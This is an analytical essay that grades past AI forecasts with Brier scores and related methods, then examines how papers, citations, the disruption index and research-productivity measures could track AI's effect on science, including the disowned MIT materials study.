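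A model's failure on a task is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because the cause can be trivial. When Dettmers first tested a small open model on fixing real software bugs, it solved almost none. He found that it kept miscopying function names. Software that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one raised the model's score to 7%, and a few more repairs raised it to 24%, about level with GPT-4o at the time. The next generation of open models mostly copied names correctly without help. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that such models could not understand a large program.

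Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Those runs would greatly strengthen the case for scaling if the resulting models handle new kinds of problem, cause and effect, and long projects well, or the sceptics' case if the models improve on familiar tests but remain unreliable elsewhere. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a single run that expensive has probably not happened yet but could be close.

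Even if current AI lacks an essential method, AGI may not be far away, because that method may not be hard to find. Companies are already looking for it with far more researchers and computing power than they had when the transformer appeared in 2017. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of the sceptics' claim, in which current AI also cannot invent the method it lacks, so people would have to find it. This version would be wrong if an AI, without a person supplying the idea, designed a learning method that clearly beat the transformer at the largest scale.

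## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but the people who make them have also predicted test scores, company revenues and mathematical results, and many of those deadlines have passed. In surveys and tournaments, most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Well-known public predictions more often erred by expecting it to improve faster than it did.

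### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance happens. Checking this takes many forecasts, because an event with a 2% chance will sometimes happen even if 2% was the right probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days could say "30%" every morning and be calibrated, but this wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

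The *Brier score* also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

score = (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

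In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their scores are

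superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both Brier scores are terrible. They are also similar, even though the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the other group did, because the Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts on this question by nearly four to one.

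The tournament had three other questions about AI test scores. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved, and the resulting Brier scores.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
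| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. But all four results were successes for AI, so anyone who believed every optimistic claim about AI would have scored perfectly. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered nuclear weapons and climate technology, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

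Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. A forecaster should probably start from the trend and depart from it only with good reason.

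### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The 421 volunteers who predicted AI progress in 2025 did better. Most were recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of the year, as Epoch AI reported them. Some volunteers also gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
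|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
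| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%, and the share of ranges for that row may still refer to the old figure.)

If forecasters are calibrated, about 80% of their ranges should contain the answer. The average of the last column is 77%, which is close, but seven questions are too few to establish calibration. If hundreds of people read the same articles and make the same mistake about revenue, their errors are not independent.

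The revenue forecasts were the least accurate. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would still have been too low with the correct one, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many volunteers assumed revenue would double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

The volunteers also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings went up, so the average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

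Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared more groups over a longer period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He is a member of the LEAP panel and scored his own forecasts with everyone else's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
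| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |

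Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. His evidence about the leaders is much weaker than his evidence about the other groups, because the leaders didn't answer a common set of questions and someone has to choose which of their remarks to count.

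Not every forecast was too low. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have a large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor, so going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 18%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40% a year later, a more than thirtyfold increase in the odds. Over the next nine months they rose to 94%, a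 larger gain in percentage points but a smaller increase in the odds, at just over twentyfold.

The largest error concerned famous unsolved problems. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in 2026, roughly 28 years earlier. The LEAP panel answered a broader question that also counted substantial help from AI. Its median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

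A few people expected this too soon. Aidan McLau, for example, gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He scores 0.36, far better than Todd, even though his prediction failed and AI succeeded more than a year before Todd's deadline. Todd also points out that Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, predicted the advance in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

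Researchers have not always been so far off. The 2016 survey asked about 32 specific milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

### Grading predictions that have no probability

The AI Futures Project scores *AI 2027* by measuring the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, which is a story and so has no Brier score. If something takes 12 months in the scenario and 16 months in reality, the pace is 75%. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures the team included and how it averaged them.

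The measured pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the team's first review, found a pace of 58% to 66% when it gave each category equal weight. The mean over the individual predictions was higher, at 75%, and the median was 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept up. The scenario had scores on the software test SWE-bench rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the scenario, at $20 billion against $18 billion, and revenue has since pulled further ahead. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The team thinks it got China wrong, because the government has not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story.

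Even if events move more slowly than the scenario, the team's own forecasts could have been too slow, because the scenario was faster than most of its writers expected. If events move at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the scenario is about 11% to 43% too fast, a smaller error than most in Todd's comparison. But the team chose the measures and did the grading itself.

The State of AI Report (2026) also grades its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The latest batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten. Up to 2024, the report did best on what companies would do (75%) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each). It says its misses were usually wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted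 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked that prediction as a miss but says it came true later.

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the report's past predictions somewhat generously. In 2021 the report predicted that a certain type of image-recognition model would match the best accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters. It grades this as correct because a Google model reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many. It grades another prediction, that regulators would investigate a media company over its AI's role in the 2024 American election, as partly right, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." But the report publishes its reasons, so anyone can regrade the predictions.

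A hit rate also depends on how ambitious the predictions are. Someone who makes only safe predictions can reach 95%, while 48% could be excellent for a list of unlikely events. The report could solve this problem with little extra work by giving a probability for each prediction.

### Predictions that came too soon

In March 2024, Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" (Inquirer, *Elon Musk*, 2024). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes a slightly softer version from an April interview, "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". In the same interview, Musk also said "probably next year, within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024), which extends the deadline to April 2026. The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* calls the March version "mostly false", since AI was already better than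 people at some things and still much worse at others. If "probably" meant 70%, Musk's Brier score is 0.49, which is worse than a coin flip but better than most of the tournament scores above.

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected that in "three to six months" the world would be one "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code". Six months later, AI was not writing 90 percent of the code in the software industry as a whole. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the 90 percent prediction false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is the wrong thing to count.

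He didn't specify whose code he meant, though, and The Information later gave the prediction as "90% of all code". Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". So the more cautious twelve-month prediction came true at Anthropic before its deadline, but not at most other companies.

In the same conversation, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two, three or maybe four years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. The deadline is therefore March 2029 at the latest. A 75% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.06 if this happens by then and 0.56 if it doesn't.

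A grader can also check a forecast against the wrong outcome. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17%. That growth shows that the advice was bad, but not that the prediction was wrong, because the prediction was about how well AI reads scans. Hospitals can keep hiring radiologists for years after software overtakes them at reading scans.

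*2025 in AI predictions* finds that most of the predictions it checked were too optimistic about AI, the opposite of Todd's conclusion. Both can be right, partly because a survey asks everyone the same question, whereas the people who make headlines with predictions for the next year tend to be those who expect the most. The events also differ, since people underestimated AI's scores on defined tests but also underestimated how long AI would take to replace workers or surpass humans at everything. Marcus did well on the second kind of question, correctly predicting that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025.

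### Old predictions of AGI itself

Predictions of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions and found that the most common one put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. They also reported that the experts contradicted one another, and that the experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

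Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistaken comparison with non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that Armstrong and Sotala's public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes a popular piece of evidence that experts know no more than non-experts, though it doesn't prove that they know more. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the original claim ten years later, in their 2026 review for RAND.

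The Maes–Garreau law, another popular claim, holds that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just before their own deaths. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who expected to upload their minds into computers thought it would happen at around the time they turned 70. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on their much larger collection of predictions and found that many of the predicted dates fell well before or well after the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts also thinks the law has little effect on predictions of human-level AI. It finds weak evidence that people favour dates about 20 years away, but little sign that this comes from bias.

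The joke that AI has always been 20 years away is partly true, and a 20-year prediction from 1970 has failed. But AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* disputes the claim that early forecasters as a group were unreasonably optimistic, though it makes an exception for a handful of very early ones. Old failures are some reason to distrust a confident date, but they can't show that today's dates are wrong, because earlier forecasters didn't have the kind of trends in test scores or computing power that forecasters now use.

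### Why a good score may not carry over to AGI

The 2022 tournament includes one of the first AGI questions that will have an answer: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, but both will be below 0.01 if he doesn't, which would hardly distinguish the two groups.

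Until then, forecasters can only hope that accuracy on short questions carries over to long ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on next year's test scores and badly calibrated on a vague event decades away. The available data don't support that hope. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Among the volunteers for 2025, those who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the AI research tests, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

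Epoch AI's example of Lifland and Erdil makes this result less surprising. Their AGI forecasts differ by many years, but Epoch AI says they disagree mainly about how much benchmarks matter, not how fast scores will rise. If both predict the same scores, no benchmark result can show which of them is right about AGI. Questions about revenue, or about how much research AI does without help, would test their disagreement better. Patel once argued that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines expected, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expected. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness.

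A long list of questions can also contain much less evidence than it seems to. Epoch AI found that scores on the five tests in its survey tend to rise together, probably because one general ability lies behind them all. If forecasters' errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, the questions are worth only as much as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, five questions are worth about 1.5, and a hundred are worth only 1.7. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but all four AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament were wrong in the same direction. People who happened to expect fast progress in general would have looked like experts on every test.

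Some of the tests have their own problems. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking but released a different version.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Confident AGI forecasts attract money and talent to AI, so a forecaster may turn out right partly because investors believed the forecast. A frightening forecast could turn out wrong because it persuaded governments to slow development. Sarma and colleagues count company spending as an implicit forecast by people with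 money at stake, but they add that the biggest spenders also make the boldest claims, so the spending and the claims are not independent evidence.

They rate trends in computing power, investment and the general move towards earlier dates as robust signals, and any specific date as a weak one. The rating for the move towards earlier dates seems too generous. They acknowledge that forecasters share social networks and incentives that can produce shared errors, so forecasters could easily all move in the same direction.

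### RAND's proposed remedies

Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to check the influential forecasting models the way scientists check climate models. The teams would rerun the code, vary the assumptions and keep comparing the predictions with events. Such checks would probably have helped already, since the AI Futures Project's first timelines model had a bug and a faulty assumption that its own team took months to find. The proposal would also require companies to disclose who pays for a benchmark and who has seen the answers.

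Tournaments could also ask about intermediate milestones, which will have answers within a few years. Forecasters could give conditional answers, such as how AGI dates would change if a government restricted chips, so that their forecasts can still be scored if policy changes. Sarma and colleagues would also bring in economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, since people with different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake. These experts would work out whether they disagree about facts, theories or values.

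The most useful milestone may be the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasts of a distant AGI would need revision once this share passes 50%, and they want companies to track it in a standard way. It bears on the real disagreement much more directly than another mathematics test does. But companies have little reason to publish it, and they would have to agree on how to count a unit of research.

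Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest timelines are right, many of their proposed investments would not mature soon enough to be useful, and yearly assessments would be too slow. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously instead. A forecaster doesn't need to wait for any institution and can start by writing down probabilities for the next six months, scoring them, and checking whether the errors are all in the same direction.

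## Measuring science through papers, citations and research productivity

If AI speeds up research in general, as Karnofsky predicts, the effect should eventually appear in every field's records of papers, citations and spending, which researchers have long used to estimate the pace of science. But AI also affects these records directly. A language model that halves the time it takes to write a paper will raise the number of papers even if nobody discovers anything new.

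### Papers and citations

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year, receive almost five times as many citations and start leading projects 1.37 years earlier than colleagues who don't.

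To find the AI users, Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts. They trained it on papers from AI journals and conferences, then compared its results with experts' labels for 1,320 papers. BERT scored 0.875, where 1 means finding every AI paper and flagging nothing else. It identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many of them use methods much older than chatbots. A chemist who gets ChatGPT to write code but never mentions it counts as a non-user.

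The comparison may largely reflect who adopts AI. A rich laboratory with plenty of data has more reason to use AI, and would probably publish more than others even without it. Hao and colleagues also classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, which makes prolific scientists more likely to count as AI users. Suppose AI had no effect on productivity and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it. A scientist with 5 papers would have a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31% chance. The AI users would therefore be far more productive on average.

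Hao and colleagues found that AI users still had an advantage over other scientists with similar early careers, and concluded that AI itself contributes to it. This answers the simplest objection, that AI users were better from the start. But scientists with similar early careers can diverge later for other reasons, and those who write more papers have more chances to write one with AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

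They also measured the range of topics by using a second language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers, apparently because AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups are working separately on the same popular problems.

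The comparison doesn't establish the claim in the study's summary that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, since AI papers are less than 1% of the total. The range across science as a whole would have shrunk only if scientists gave up other topics to write those papers, rather than writing them on top of their usual work.

### Language models and polished writing

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) came closer to measuring an effect by following the same authors over time. It used 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify machine-assisted writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the words in the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter of language models from the first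 abstract that looked machine-assisted.

After adopting language models, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mainly social science) than similar authors who had not adopted them. The adoption date is a weak point because it always falls in a month when the author posted something. If an author returns to publishing after a quiet year, the increase can look like an effect of the language model.

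Much of the gain probably comes from easier writing. Output rose by 43% to 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, but by only 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Better ideas or faster analysis would presumably help both groups about equally, but help with English is most useful to people who learned it as a second language.

Polished prose used to be a rough sign of good research. Among papers with no detected AI help, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but the reverse was true among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading AI conference. Authors with weak results may rely on language models more, so this does not prove that the models make research worse. But editors who used writing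 quality to decide which papers deserved a close reading can no longer do so, and they now have more papers to read.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports 743 new arXiv papers on combinatorics, a branch of mathematics, in July 2026, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. METR warns against treating this count as an index of discoveries, and looks at solved problems separately. Some of the extra papers may well contain important proofs, but the count doesn't measure how many do.

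AI also affects citations, which should help separate good papers from bad ones because nobody has to cite a bad paper. In Hao's data, AI papers receive almost twice as many citations a year as other papers, perhaps partly because AI is fashionable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopt AI cite newer and slightly less famous work, so a citation count from 2026 does not measure quite the same thing as one from 2019.

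Some citations are also made up. Fortune (2026) reported that the startup GPTZero checked more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and found hundreds of citations invented by AI in at least 53 of them. Those papers are about 1% of the sample, too few to distort most totals, but at least three reviewers had read each one without catching the fake citations.

### The disruption index

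The *disruption index* is an attempt to measure novelty from what later authors cite alongside a paper. If they cite the paper but not the earlier work it used, the paper has presumably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has built on it. The index is

*D* = (*I* − *J*) / (*I* + *J* + *K*)

where *I* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *J* is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *K* is the number that cite only the references. Researchers usually count citations for five years. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a more disruptive paper.

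Suppose eight later papers cite a paper. Six of them cite none of its references, two also cite its references, and four other papers cite only the references. The first row of the table gives the original paper's score. Each of the other rows gives its score after a change unrelated to its originality.

| Situation | *I* | *J* | *K* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
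| Later authors write longer reference lists | 5 | 3 | 12 | 0.10 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that average disruption scores had been falling for decades, a finding often cited as evidence that science is slowing down. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed faulty records like the one in the last row. When they counted citations over ten years, 98% of the papers with the maximum score of 1 had no references on record. If missing references are more common among older papers, they raise the early averages and make disruption appear to decline.

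*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the decline remains after excluding papers that lack references. *Dimensions* (2023) had also reproduced the decline with a different citation database, but this is weaker support because both databases could be missing the same old reference lists.

Another criticism would apply even if the records were perfect. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that as reference lists get longer, *K* grows without limit and pushes the score towards zero, whatever scientists discover. Some researchers therefore leave *K* out. But *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) points out that habits such as citing one's own papers raise *J* too, so this version is also biased. This criticism is harder to answer than the one about missing records, because researchers can delete bad records but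 cannot remove the differences between how scientists cited in 1950 and in 2010.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) adds that nobody knows which citations reflect real intellectual influence, so it is unclear how well any version of the index measures originality. The decline may still be real, but it is poor evidence about the pace of discovery.

Language models could move the index in either direction. If they help authors find more relevant work, reference lists will get longer and scores will tend to fall. Scores will tend to rise if the models invent references, because databases cannot match these to real papers and the recorded lists get shorter. The index is also too slow to help forecast whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027, since a paper from 2026 will not have a five-year score until 2031.

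### Research productivity

Economists can avoid citations in fields where progress itself has a number, such as the yield of a crop. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers

Their best-known example is Moore's law. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year, while the industry's research effort rose 18-fold. With constant productivity, 18 times the effort would have made chips improve 18 times as fast. Their rate of improvement stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell about 5% a year for crop yields, and 41-fold since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole.

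These figures depend heavily on whose research counts. For Moore's law, the fall in research productivity ranged from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on which companies and spending Bloom and colleagues included. The researchers also treat every 35% gain as the same amount of progress, although a 35% gain meant fewer than a thousand extra transistors on a 1971 chip and means billions on a modern one. They concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

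AI would have to offset this downward trend before productivity could rise. A decline of 6.8% a year lowers productivity by about 29% in five years. AI that made research 40% more productive over that time would only keep productivity flat, and someone unaware of the earlier trend would conclude that AI had no effect.

The result also depends on whether AI counts as research effort. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing all research spending, including equipment, by the average pay of skilled workers. This method counts AI agents and computing as effort in proportion to their cost. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, and AI raises its progress from 10% to 20% a year. The table shows how its research productivity changes.

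| Yearly spending on AI | Effective researchers | Productivity if only people count | Productivity if AI spending counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1,050 | Doubles | Rises 1.9-fold |
| $200 million | 2,000 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| $400 million | 3,000 | Doubles | Falls by a third |

Progress doubles in every row, but research productivity can rise or fall. The last row is plausible. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At $200,000 per researcher, that adds three effective researchers for every human one. If OpenAI had no other research costs, its research would have to go four times as fast to keep research productivity constant. The speedup actually needed is smaller, because OpenAI already spent heavily on computers for experiments and presumably pays less than list price for its own AI.

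Counting AI by its cost also makes a fall in its price look like a gain in productivity. If an agent becomes half as expensive, it counts as half as much effort, even though it does the same work. This suits a finance ministry that wants to know what its research budget buys. But a forecaster who wants to know whether ideas are getting harder to find should count an agent that does one person's work as one researcher, whatever it costs. The takeoff models count AI this way, treating twice as many AI researchers as twice the research effort. Statisticians could publish both productivity measures alongside the plain growth rate, which matters most to people waiting for a cure.

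### The disowned materials study

A randomised experiment would avoid the problem of who adopts AI. A company could give an AI tool to randomly chosen scientists first and compare their output with that of scientists still waiting for it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper that seemed to report such an experiment. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* describes his account of a large, unnamed American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. In his account, the scientists specified the properties they wanted in a material, and the tool generated recipes for them to choose from.

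According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the paper claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, applied for 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations than teams without it. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it, although no journal had published it.

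Acemoglu and Autor later became concerned and alerted MIT. After a confidential review, the university stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws. Slashdot, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that Toner-Rodgers told other students he had used real company data but had faked the agreement allowing him to use it.

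A specialist could have spotted one warning sign from the paper alone. The BS Detector, a newsletter that examined the study, found it bizarre that one company would do so much research spread so evenly across materials ranging from metal alloys to biomaterials. Very few real companies came close to that description. The results were also unusually tidy, with a clear effect on nearly every measure.

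A journal can withhold a company's name from readers and still have an editor confirm with the company that the experiment took place. Economists at MIT have discussed inspecting students' raw data. A forecaster who raised an estimate because of the 44% figure should lower it again and check whether later reports still rely on that figure. The paper's collapse removes the evidence the paper seemed to add in November 2024 that AI helps materials scientists, but it is not evidence that AI fails to help them.

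### Proposals for an official index

The U.S. Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to use AI to "double the productivity and impact" of American research within a decade, but the government has not settled how to measure this. By Bloom's measure, research productivity across the economy has been falling by about 5% a year. Doubling it in ten years would bring it to more than three times the level it would reach if that decline continued.

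The closest thing to an official proposal for measuring this came from a February 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, mainly from universities and science charities. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) reports a strong consensus that counts of papers and citations are poor measures of productivity. Participants suggested tracking new capabilities, validated models and progress on the mission's chosen challenges. They also wanted to shorten the time from discovery to practical impact, which they put at about 20 years. At that pace, most of the practical impact of a ten-year programme would appear after it ended. Some participants called for "fuzzy" measures that researchers would find hard to game, but these would also make it hard to show that the programme had failed.

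In a July White House report to the president, Kratsios (2026, *Science*) argues that scientific productivity has slowed despite growing investment. He wants each federal science agency to have a unit that runs controlled experiments on how it reviews and funds research. Such a unit could also produce better evidence about AI by giving AI tools to randomly chosen grant holders and comparing their results with everyone else's, the kind of experiment the MIT paper only appeared to describe.

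OpenAI's *Speeding Up Science* suggests seven measures for the government to track. Six cover access to computing and data, the use of AI, and the number of AI-related papers and patents. All six could rise without AI making any difference to discovery. The seventh, the number of researchers or the amount of research spending per discovery, is close to the inverse of Bloom's ratio. But it requires someone to count discoveries, and OpenAI's examples of discoveries include new compounds, so an AI could improve the figure just by listing a million possible compounds.

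Existing trackers also mostly measure AI use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on science, and *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the report's count of about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, has recommended that the US science statistics agency add AI adoption to its surveys. *A new impact for an AI-mediated science* (Favoretto) proposes an "AI Impact Index" and compares it with citation measures, so the index looks more like an alternative to citation counts than a measure of how fast science is advancing.

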